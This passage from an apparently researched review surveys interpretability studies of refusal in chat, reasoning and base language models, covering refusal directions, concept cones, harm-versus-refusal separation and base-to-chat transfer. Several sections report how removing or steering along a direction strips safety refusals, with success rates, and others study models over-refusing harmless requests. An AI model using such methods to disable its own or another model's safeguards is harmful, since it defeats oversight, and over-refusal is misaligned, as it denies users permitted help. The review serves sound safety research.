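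The size of the effect also differs between model families, but studies don't always rank the families in the same order. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions increased refusals of acceptable prompts most in Llama models, less in Qwen models and least in Gemma models. In the earlier *COSMIC* tests, however, Gemma 2 9B refused as often as Llama 3.1 8B. Each study used its own prompts and its own way of computing and applying directions, so neither result is strong evidence of how the families themselves compare.

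Adding the refusal direction more strongly doesn't always make a model refuse more. In a separate experiment, Siu and colleagues tried to restore refusals in five models that had lost most of them, some through steering and some through further training by hobbyists. Adding the direction at its normal strength reduced harmful answers by 10 to 20%. At two or three times that strength, Gemma 2 9B gave more harmful answers than it had before the direction was added. This would not happen if refusal simply increased with the score along the direction. The researchers concluded that either refusal isn't linear in these models or the difference between averages doesn't capture it properly. These models had already been altered to refuse less, so the problem may be smaller in ordinary chat models.

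### Reasoning models

An ordinary chat model begins its answer as soon as the request ends. If it is going to open with "I'm sorry", the information that leads to those words must already be present at the chat template's closing tokens, where Arditi and colleagues measured it. A reasoning model first works through the request in a long passage called a chain of thought, and it can settle on a refusal anywhere in that passage.

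In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether the earlier result carries over to four open reasoning models. Three had learned to reason by imitating the output of larger models. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had gone through reinforcement learning, including training to reason about safety rules before answering.

Each model wrote several chains of thought for the same prompt, then several answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with one another more than answers from different chains did. In GPT-OSS-20B, fixing the chain made it almost certain whether the model would refuse or comply. In a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence could determine the outcome on some prompts. Of two openings with nearly the same meaning, one led to refusal and the other to compliance almost every time. So for some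 prompts, whether the model would refuse was not yet determined at the end of the request.

The researchers then computed two refusal directions for each model, one from the tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the chain of thought. For both, they compared prompts that the model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered. The table gives the share of 487 harmful or borderline prompts that each model refused, before and after the removal test.

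| Reasoning model | Normal refusal rate | End-of-prompt direction removed | Chain-of-thought direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The table could miss partial refusal, so it may not fully repeat the original result. Yamaguchi and colleagues counted a prompt as refused only if its answers averaged below 0.4 on a scale from 0 (flat refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If a model refused a prompt half the time and complied fully the other half, it would average 0.5, and the table would show no refusal. Something like this may have happened with GPT-OSS-20B. With the chain-of-thought direction removed, it averaged only 0.52 on 24 prompts that all four models normally refused. Unfinished answers counted as 0, but it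 finished nearly all of its answers, so it was probably still refusing some of the time. With the end-of-prompt direction removed, its finished answers scored high, but it averaged only 0.56 because about 40% of its attempts never finished.

Removing the refusal direction also damaged these models more than ordinary chat models. Scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30% in relative terms, and some of GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought got stuck in loops or turned into gibberish. This weakens the evidence that refusal depends on the direction, since a model can also stop refusing because it has stopped working. The evidence still counts, because a high compliance score requires a specific and convincing answer, which a broken model would rarely produce.

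Reblitz-Richardson, however, reports in an appendix that no single direction removed refusal from GPT-OSS-20B on requests that weren't used to find it. The generous definition of "not refused" in the table could explain some of the disagreement, as could differences in the prompts and in how each study computed its directions. Until someone tests both sets of directions on the same requests with the same scoring, we can't conclude that one direction controls refusal in GPT-OSS-20B as it does in Llama 3 8B.

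In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) help explain why steering is less simple in reasoning models. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 100 harmful requests that it normally refused, then steered it away from refusal and varied only the chain of thought. The model complied with 39% of the requests when they kept the original chain, written without steering, 70% when they left out the chain, and 94% when the model wrote a new chain under steering.

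The original chain of thought therefore helped maintain the refusal. Once the model had written reasons to decline, shifting its activations was often not enough to change the answer. In another test, Yang and colleagues stopped steering the model but gave it a chain of thought it had written while steered. The model complied in 48% of cases, so the text alone produced about half of the steering's effect. The researchers concluded that the model's refusals depend on both its activations and its written reasoning.

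They tested only one model and didn't establish which parts of the reasoning mattered. The unsteered chains often contained ethical objections that the steered ones lacked, but they didn't delete those sentences to test whether the refusals would disappear. Their figures are also hard to reconcile with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues. In the same model, removing the end-of-prompt direction gave an average compliance score of only 0.29 on the 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, even though the model wrote a new chain each time. Deleting a direction is a weaker intervention than pushing activations the opposite way along it, which may explain part of the difference.

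With the same model and the same direction, steering reversed between 39% and 94% of refusals, depending on how the chain of thought was treated. This affects comparisons between a base model and a chat version that reasons. A base model that answers immediately has no chain of thought, so the two could respond differently to steering because of the written reasoning, even if the direction worked identically in both.

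## What the direction represents, and whether there is only one

Requests to a chat model fall into four groups, depending on whether the request is harmful and whether the model refuses it.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Usual outcome | Missed refusal |
| Harmless request | Over-refusal | Usual outcome |

The difference-in-means method that Arditi and colleagues used mostly compares harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers, so the resulting direction may represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both. This ambiguity matters for base models, which could represent harm without any tendency to refuse.

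Harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses help to separate harm from refusal. An appendix to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses both kinds to study the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Among harmful requests, the difference between refused and answered ones had an average cosine of 0.47 with the usual refusal direction. Among harmless requests, the average was only 0.10. If the usual direction represented refusal alone, both figures should be high. However, neither comparison isolates refusal perfectly, since the harmful requests that a model answers are probably milder than the ones it refuses.

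### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. It tests the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The model has processed the whole request by either position, but leaving out the template's closing tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. Some of the computation that leads to refusal apparently happens while the models process those tokens, although the unfamiliar format could also have made them refuse less.

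The researchers then looked at where the unusual cases fell. For each activation a, they computed

s = cos(a, average refused harmful request) − cos(a, average answered harmless request)

A positive s means the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the request, activations grouped requests by whether they were harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered mostly had a positive s, and harmless requests that it refused mostly had a negative one. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and activations grouped requests by whether the model would refuse. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

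This gave each model a harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the request, and a refusal direction, taken from the end of the template. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between them was about 0.1. For comparison, activations for new requests had an average cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model refused and −0.14 when it answered.

Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective. These refusal rates can't show whether the two directions do different things, because a model would refuse whether the added direction made it misclassify the request as harmful or triggered refusal directly.

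The decisive experiment used "Certainly" to signal harm, so that it could be told apart from refusal, which would favor "No". After each request, the researchers asked whether it could cause harm, and the model was supposed to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed Qwen2's answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results were similar for the other models and other wordings of the question.

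This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of the request and that the refusal direction mostly affects something else. It is less certain what the refusal direction represents. Pushing the opposite way along it tended to produce "Certainly" even for harmless requests, so it might represent a broad tendency towards negative replies, including refusals. Harm may also have more than one direction, since the harmfulness directions differed between types of risk, whereas the refusal directions for those types were more alike.

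### How closely harm and refusal align

The cosine between the harm and refusal directions depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions at every layer of two chat models, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine peaked around layer 12 of 32 and was lowest in the late layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rose more sharply only at the last layer. A researcher studying Llama could therefore conclude that harm and refusal were closely linked or nearly separate, depending on whether they measured at layer 12 or layer 27.

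The overlap between harm and refusal also depends on which tokens are used to compute the directions. Chua and colleagues computed another pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the models' answers. At layer 27, the cosine between these harm and refusal directions was 0.27 for Llama but 0.69 for Qwen. In Qwen, then, the two were well separated while the model processed a request but much less so while it wrote a reply. They repeated the analysis on Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 models. Harm and refusal were separable in the answers of all five families, but the degree of separation in the prompt varied and was clearest in Llama and Gemma.

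Other studies also find a weak link between harmfulness and refusal. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports low cosines across layers between harmfulness directions and directions that separate successful attempts to get harmful answers from failed ones. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) compared the strength of the harm and refusal signals across 18 languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal, with a correlation of −0.68. The correlation was −0.79 in Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, but +0.53 in Qwen2.5 7B.

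The separation appears in several model families, but its size and even the sign of the relationship differ between them, so a finding about how harm leads to refusal in one chat model may not hold in another, let alone in a base model.

### Cones of refusal directions

Separating harm from refusal doesn't tell us how many directions can produce a refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions by optimization instead of averaging activations. They looked for vectors that would make refusal steadily more likely as more of the vector was added, and whose removal would stop refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones.

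They then searched for whole regions in which every direction had these properties. Such a region, which they call a concept cone, consists of all the vectors of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to one another. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative, and a mixture such as (0.6, 0.8) belongs to it. The λs can't be negative because a negative amount of a refusal direction would work against refusal. A cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so its dimension is more informative than a count of the directions inside it.

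Wollschläger and colleagues tested cones by drawing 256 directions at random from each and removing each direction in turn. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the chat models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone did worse as its dimension grew. This decline was slower in larger Qwen2.5 models, perhaps because their activations have more room for separate directions. Each activation has 5,120 numbers in Qwen2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B version.

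Directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can mix them. Suppose an activation is (4, 2), and a later layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, which gives (4, 4). If someone removes the first direction before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 2). The layer then has nothing to add, so the second coordinate stays at 2 instead of rising to 4. The researchers saw the same effect in real models, where removing one refusal direction weakened another in later layers even though the two were at right angles.

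They therefore set a stricter standard, counting two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to this standard and still affected refusal more than random directions did, although each new one had a smaller effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once reduced refusals further, and removing four or more worked better than removing the usual difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not bring the same improvement. This suggests that the independent directions affect different parts of the process that leads to refusal.

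Optimization can also find directions that work when researchers impose them but that the model seldom uses on its own. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that changing a prompt's text could weaken one of the independent directions, so that direction does respond to ordinary input. But they trained all their directions to reproduce the same example answers, which they had generated with the usual refusal direction. They note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

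Ifebi and colleagues fitted five-dimensional cones to English prompts and checked how well each direction separated harmful from harmless requests in other languages. The first direction carried over to many languages, but the other four had separations that were near zero or reversed. They concluded that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional. They chose directions that separated activations well, without steering the models, so the four extra directions may not cause refusals in any language. Part of the result may also follow from the geometry. If the first direction already lies along the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations, directions at right angles to it will show little separation between those averages.

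### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete, needs an ability the model lacks, or treats the model as a person with a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 sets of prompts covering such cases, along with several kinds of harmful request and a set of harmless prompts that only look dangerous. For each set, the researchers computed a direction from 32 prompts that should lead to a refusal and 32 that should not. They tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an early Qwen 7B.

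In Gemma, the cosines between directions from different sets were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Random variation in the prompts can't explain this, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind of request typically had cosines of 0.95 or more. The directions for harmful requests resembled one another more than they resembled those for incomplete or impossible requests.

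Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The test set had 200 prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Gemma refused at least 92% of both kinds whichever direction was added. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests raised refusals only to about two thirds in Llama and had almost no effect in Qwen. Differences between directions are hard to see once a model refuses nearly everything, but the researchers also tried lower strengths and found broadly the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts.

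The directions differed most clearly in the stated reasons for refusal. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all the refusals they classified were based on its limitations. With the direction for inappropriate topics, all were based on safety or ethics. The reasons matched the directions less closely in the other two models, where the first direction produced safety refusals more often than any other kind.

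Removing directions gave different results. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model no longer refused after the researchers removed one direction.

| Chat model | Least effective of the 11 directions | Most effective of the 11 directions | Direction from a mix of all 11 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
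| Qwen 7B | 0.9% | 73.5% | 87.1% |

A direction computed from all the sets together worked far better than most of the separate ones, which the researchers took as evidence of a large shared component. The low figures for single directions are surprising, given that Arditi and colleagues eliminated nearly all of Llama 3 8B's refusals by removing one direction. The figures are also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, where removing a safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of safety-related prompts. The different prompts may explain part of the discrepancy.

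To see what the directions had in common, the researchers applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma and Llama. These are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A small core of features appeared across the kinds of refusal, while a larger number appeared in only one or a few kinds. Adding the average of ten refusal features again increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while adding random features had much weaker effects.

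### How many directions can share one effect

A model can have many refusal directions and still behave as if it had one. Suppose activations have three coordinates, and later layers produce a refusal whenever the first is above 2.5. The other two affect only the wording. The direction for harmful requests is u = (1, 1, 0), and the direction for impossible ones is v = (1, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.5, about the same as for many pairs of refusal directions in Gemma. Adding either direction raises the first coordinate by the same amount, so both have the same effect on whether the model refuses.

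Adding 2u moves a harmless request at (1, 0, 0) to (3, 2, 0), and adding 2v moves it to (3, 0, 2). The first coordinate is 3 in both cases, so the model refuses, though with different wording. A study that only counted refusals would find no difference between u and v, even though they are 60 degrees apart.

Removing a direction stops refusal only if it is closer to the first coordinate's own direction than addition requires. If a harmful request is at (6, 0, 0), removing u leaves (3, −3, 0), where the first coordinate is still above the threshold, so the model keeps refusing. The average of u and v, (1, 0.5, 0.5), is closer to the first coordinate's direction. Removing it leaves (2, −2, −2), and the model answers. Similarly, averaging over many kinds of refusal tends to cancel their differences and keep what they share, which would explain why the mixed direction in the table did so well.

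The independent directions in Gemma 2 2B suggest that real models have several partly separate routes to refusal, whereas the example assumes that everything passes through one coordinate. The shared component may therefore be the largest route but not the only one.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Many refusals by base models are incompetent refusals, in which the model claims ignorance. If these use the same internal direction as objections to harm, a high score along the refusal direction could reflect either.

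*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* tests this with 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, and another makes a similar request about a real but sensitive target. Each of these two prompts has a nearly identical control that the model should answer. The researchers computed a knowledge direction and a safety direction by subtracting the controls, which largely removes differences of topic and wording. They used the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and further-trained copies of all three.

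At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79. The paper also reports that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction, taken at length 1, lies along a common direction halfway between them. This sounds like stronger evidence of overlap but is the same fact in another form. For two directions of length 1 with cosine c, the part of each along the halfway direction is

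√((1 + c) / 2)

which gives 0.92 for a cosine of 0.70 and 0.95 for 0.79.

A simple classifier trained to recognize safety refusals from activations also separated knowledge refusals from their controls with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that the model's computation first determines whether it will refuse, and that its last layers then determine the reason. In a Llama model, the shared direction made words such as "sorry" more likely and words such as "sure" less likely. The difference between the directions separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

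The researchers kept only the sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the results cover only clear cases. If base models work in a similar way, the usual refusal direction could respond to "I don't know how" as well as "I won't help with that". The late layers would be a better place to look for the difference between the two.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusals complicate this account. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B on harmless tasks, such as translating a sentence or judging its sentiment. The model sometimes refused these tasks because the text was alarming.

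The average direction for over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests, had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Over-refusals did not share a single region, because refused translation and sentiment requests each stayed close to other requests for the same task. Removing the usual refusal direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but had a smaller effect on over-refusals. Steering with a separate direction for each task eliminated over-refusals and had less effect on refusals of harmful requests.

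Maskey and colleagues also found that over-refusals varied along more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests did. Some of the extra dimensions may reflect what the user asked the model to do with the text, rather than separate refusal mechanisms. The over-refusals came from several tasks, and the activations differed strongly between tasks whether or not the model refused.

### Persona

A direction can also affect refusal without resembling the refusal direction. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting activations when the model was told to be compliant and when it was told the opposite. The cosine between this direction and the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5 7B, whereas a vector that simply cancelled refusal would have a cosine of −1.

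Adding the persona direction at layer 20 nevertheless lowered Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. Most of Llama's new answers weren't straightforward compliance, since 56% of all its answers were incoherent or otherwise degraded. Zhong and Li then tried to restore Llama's refusals by adding the refusal direction. This had almost no effect at layer 14, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised the refusal rate to 65.5%. They concluded that the model first computes a refusal signal, and the persona then controls whether that signal reaches the output.

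Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8%, but this largely undid the researchers' own change, since they had added the direction at that layer. The result at layer 22 is more informative because two layers had processed the altered activations by then. Removing the persona direction there restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. Removal at layer 18 failed, as expected, because the researchers hadn't yet added anything at that point. The experiment shows that the persona direction can block refusal in late layers, but not that the persona normally acts only there.

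A base model has no trained persona, and the template determines which character it continues. This could help explain why describing a polite assistant raised Pythia 12B's refusal rate so much. The description may have made the model more likely to show a tendency it already had. If so, a low refusal rate under a plain template would not rule out a refusal mechanism. Nobody has tested this explanation by steering Pythia, and the model's many incompetent refusals mean that other explanations are possible.

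### What follows for comparing base and chat models

Even a chat model can have information about whether a request is harmful and still not refuse it, so a harm direction in a base model is not by itself a refusal mechanism. Ifebi and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with different amounts of training data. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of them in the languages with the most data, such as English and Spanish, but over 70% in groups with less data, which included Turkish, Hindi and Swahili. In those groups, a simple classifier could usually still separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations.

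In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, models' harm scores at the end of the request were almost unchanged after a small amount of further training led them to accept harmful requests. The paper reports similar results for the refusal representation at the end of the template. So even a direction that controlled refusal in the original chat model can remain detectable after the model has mostly stopped refusing.

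The chat model's refusal direction may represent both harmfulness and refusal, so Arditi and colleagues' measurement in base models could reflect harmfulness alone. Base models that refuse a moderate share of harmful requests offer a better test. Chat models answer few harmful requests, but the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused some and not others, so researchers could compare the requests it refused with those it didn't while keeping harm roughly constant. They would still need to separate objections from incompetent refusals and use steering to test whether the resulting direction has any effect.

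The other consequence is that when a study computes one vector for a base model and one for its chat version, each may be only one of many that work. The vectors can still be very reproducible. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) recomputed refusal directions from resampled prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, and the cosines mostly stayed above 0.9, though they fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in the early and middle layers of the post-trained Qwen3 models. A much lower cosine between a base model and its chat version is therefore unlikely to be sampling noise.

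In the three-coordinate example, suppose that the base model's vector is (1, 1, 0) and the chat model's is (1, −1, 0). Their cosine is zero, yet adding either one raises the first coordinate, which controls refusal, by the same amount. Comparing only these two vectors would miss that shared effect. A comparison could also overstate what the models share, because both could have the same harm direction when only one connects it to refusal. Comparing several directions at several layers makes the first mistake less likely, but only steering both models can show whether a direction has the same effect in each.

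## Comparing and steering base and chat versions of the same model

Researchers can test whether a base model and its chat version refuse in the same way by computing a refusal direction in one and using it to steer the other. Steering the chat model with the base model's direction is called forward transfer, and steering the base model with the chat model's direction is called backward transfer. For refusal, backward transfer has mostly worked and forward transfer mostly hasn't. From these results, one group concluded that chat training reinforces an existing mechanism, and another that it changes the refusal direction.

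### Reading the chat model's direction in the base model

Arditi and colleagues made the earliest of these comparisons for the refusal direction in an appendix to their 2024 paper. They asked whether safety training creates the direction or uses one the base model already has. For four models, they measured how closely the activations of the base and chat versions matched the chat model's refusal direction, without steering either version.

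In both versions, cosine similarity with the refusal direction was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, so Arditi and colleagues described the direction as repurposed. But they also believed that base models do not refuse harmful requests. If so, the direction could not have controlled refusal before chat training, though it may have had another role. The measurement is also correlational, so a base model could separate the two kinds of request along this direction without using it to refuse.

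Nor does the measurement show that the two versions have similar refusal directions of their own. Let b be the difference between the base model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and let c be the chat model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Along c, the base model's average scores for the two kinds of request differ by

gap = b · c = |b| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. The gap is positive whenever the angle is less than 90 degrees. Suppose that b has length 10 and the cosine is only 0.2, which makes the gap 2. If scores within each group typically vary by 0.5, the gap is four times that variation, and the chat model's direction separates the groups almost perfectly. Yet the two directions are 78 degrees apart. Arditi and colleagues reported cosines instead of scores, but much the same holds for cosines if the activations have similar lengths.

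### Steering base models with either direction

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute a refusal direction in each of the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They then steered each base model with its own direction and with the one from its chat version.

For the addition test, the researchers multiplied the direction by an adjustable strength and added it at every token, at the layer it came from. Without steering, the base models refused about half of the 100 harmful requests. With a direction from either the base or the chat version, they refused more than 88%. The two directions almost always produced slightly different answers. Adding them also made the base models refuse harmless requests from Alpaca.

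The refusals of harmless requests are more informative because the base model refuses hardly any of these requests on its own. It already refuses half of the harmful requests, so a small change may be enough to make it refuse the rest. Since the chat model's direction could make it refuse harmless requests too, the base model must already have some way of turning that direction into a refusal.

That process could be fairly shallow. The direction may only need to make "Sorry" a more likely first word, because base models tend to complete a refusal once it has started. Qi and colleagues showed this by supplying the opening words. If so, a base model could refuse under steering even if it doesn't normally connect harmful requests with refusals.

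The removal test is better evidence of such a connection because it starts with refusals that the base model produces without steering. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the refusal direction at every layer and token nearly ended the base model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the direction came from the chat model. Those refusals must therefore have depended on something at least partly along the chat model's direction. Kissane and colleagues counted refusals by their opening phrases, so a model that produced nonsense after the removal would also have scored low. They read answers by hand to check for this.

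Kissane and colleagues inferred from these results that the Qwen and Gemma base models already use the chat model's refusal mechanism, and that chat training reinforces it. The removal test provides causal evidence that these two base models use the mechanism, which Arditi and colleagues' measurement could not provide. But it shows only that refusal in the base models depends on a direction that also matters in the chat models. Chat training could have strengthened that mechanism and added others.

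### The LLaMA 1 exception

Adding the refusal direction from either the base or the chat version made LLaMA 1 7B refuse more, much as it did with the other two base models. But the direction computed from the base model's own activations often produced incompetent refusals.

Steering LLaMA 1 along the refusal direction could cause refusals, but removing the direction did not stop the model from refusing harmful requests, so its ordinary refusals did not depend on it. In Vicuna 7B, the chat version of LLaMA 1, removing the direction found in Vicuna's own activations stopped refusals, but removing the one from LLaMA 1 did not. The direction that controlled Vicuna's refusals apparently became important only during chat training.

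Kissane and colleagues considered several explanations. LLaMA 1's refusals might depend on more than one direction, or incompetent refusals might have a separate direction, which researchers would have to find with different prompts. The model was also weaker than the others, and its training data were older.

A separate direction for incompetent refusals fits the answers the researchers saw under steering. It fits less well with the fact that *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found a large overlap between the two kinds of refusal in chat models, because removing either direction should then weaken both. However, chat training might have produced that overlap, in which case we could infer little from it about LLaMA 1.

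If several directions each sustain LLaMA 1's refusals, removing them together should reduce refusals more than removing one, as Wollschläger and colleagues found in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Repeating the experiment on LLaMA 1 would show whether its refusals have many partial causes or do not depend on the directions researchers have tried.

### An early success with forward transfer

The first attempt at forward transfer came before the work on a single refusal direction. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) computes steering directions for seven behaviours, including refusal, from multiple-choice questions. For each question, the researchers compared the model's activations on an answer that showed the behaviour with those on the opposite answer.

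They computed these directions in the base version of Llama 2 7B and added them to the chat version. The effect transferred well, especially between layers 10 and 15. The cosine between the base and chat directions generally fell in later layers but peaked between layers 7 and 15. The researchers took this peak as a sign that reinforcement learning from human feedback had changed the representations in those layers less.

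This method is useful for studying base models because the researchers write the refusing answer themselves, so the model doesn't have to refuse anything for them to compute a direction. A direction computed from ordinary harmful and harmless requests may contain little information about refusal if the base model rarely refuses.

But the evidence for refusal is weak. In a separate test on written answers, the researchers steered Llama 2 7B's chat version with its own refusal direction, and GPT-4 rated how strongly the answers showed refusal. The average rating was 4.60 with the direction subtracted, 4.62 without steering and 4.62 with the direction added. Since even the chat model's own direction had almost no effect on written refusals, successful transfer from the base model is probably better evidence about multiple-choice answers or other behaviours than about written refusals.

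### Forward transfer of the refusal direction

Du and colleagues tested forward transfer on written refusals. They computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, choosing the layer and token position that worked best in each model. They then removed a direction from post-trained models to try to stop them from refusing 100 harmful prompts, and added one to try to make them refuse 100 harmless prompts. Without steering, these models refused 0% to 3% of the harmless prompts.

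| Post-trained model | Harmful prompts refused without steering | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless prompts refused with own direction added | With base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |

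In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version, forward transfer failed on both tests. Removing the chat model's own direction stopped nearly all refusals, but removing the base model's direction stopped only three in a hundred, which could be due to chance. Adding the chat model's own direction made it refuse every harmless prompt, while adding the base model's direction produced only eight refusals.

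The failure is specific to refusal. Du and colleagues used a similar method to make the Llama models judge true statements as false and false ones as true. On a scale where 1 means a complete reversal, the base model's truthfulness direction scored within 0.04 of the post-trained model's own on all six test sets. So a direction from the base model can steer these chat models well when the two versions represent the concept in the same way.

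When Du and colleagues copied activations that carried a fact from the base model into the post-trained one, the post-trained model could almost always use them, but copying in the other direction often failed. They concluded that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model can't use. The steering studies found roughly the opposite pattern for refusal, with the chat model's direction working better in the base model than the base model's direction did in the chat model. This suggests that post-training affects refusal differently from facts.

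### The supervised fine-tuning model

Adding the base direction to the SFT-only model made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts, more than the 59% that the base model refused with the same direction added. Forward transfer therefore worked well for the SFT-only model on the addition test.

The removal test shows much less about the SFT model, because no single direction that Du and colleagues tried came close to controlling its refusals. Removing the base direction had no effect, and removing the SFT model's own direction only lowered refusals from 99% to 79%. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* reports a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, where removing the refusal direction had a much smaller effect after SFT than after the later stages of training.

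Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is easier to steer because it is more inclined to refuse, and that the preference optimization used for the Instruct model may have reduced this tendency. But the SFT model was trained on the Tülu 3 data, while Meta trained the Instruct model with its own data and recipe, so the SFT model is not an earlier stage of the Instruct model. The 77-point difference between them could therefore come from the training examples rather than the training method.

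Even so, the SFT model's direction transferred fairly well to the Instruct model. Removing it lowered refusals from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the model refuse 98% of harmless prompts. Two teams had trained the same base model separately on different data, yet their refusal directions were partly interchangeable. The base model's direction was not interchangeable with theirs, which suggests that the main change happens early in post-training.

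*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) supports this with a broader test on four model families. The researchers took a refusal direction from an SFT checkpoint and added it to the model at a range of strengths after further training. They then repeated the test with a direction recomputed from the further-trained model. If only the new direction worked, training had moved the direction, and if neither worked, training had made refusal harder to steer. For all but one of the training methods, the old direction still worked, usually about as well as the new one. The exception was amplification forward steering, after which both directions worked less well.

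### Partial transfer in Qwen and Gemma

Du and colleagues concluded that the base directions of Qwen and Gemma couldn't steer their chat versions either. That is a fair description of Gemma, but for Qwen it overlooks a large effect. To compare the models, one can divide the effect of the base direction by that of the chat model's own direction:

transfer = (change caused by base direction) / (change caused by own direction)

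For removal in Qwen, this gives (85 − 13) / (85 − 4), or 89%. The same calculation gives 11% for Gemma and 3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For addition, Qwen's figure is (27 − 3) / (68 − 3), or 37%, compared with 10% for Gemma and 8% for Llama.

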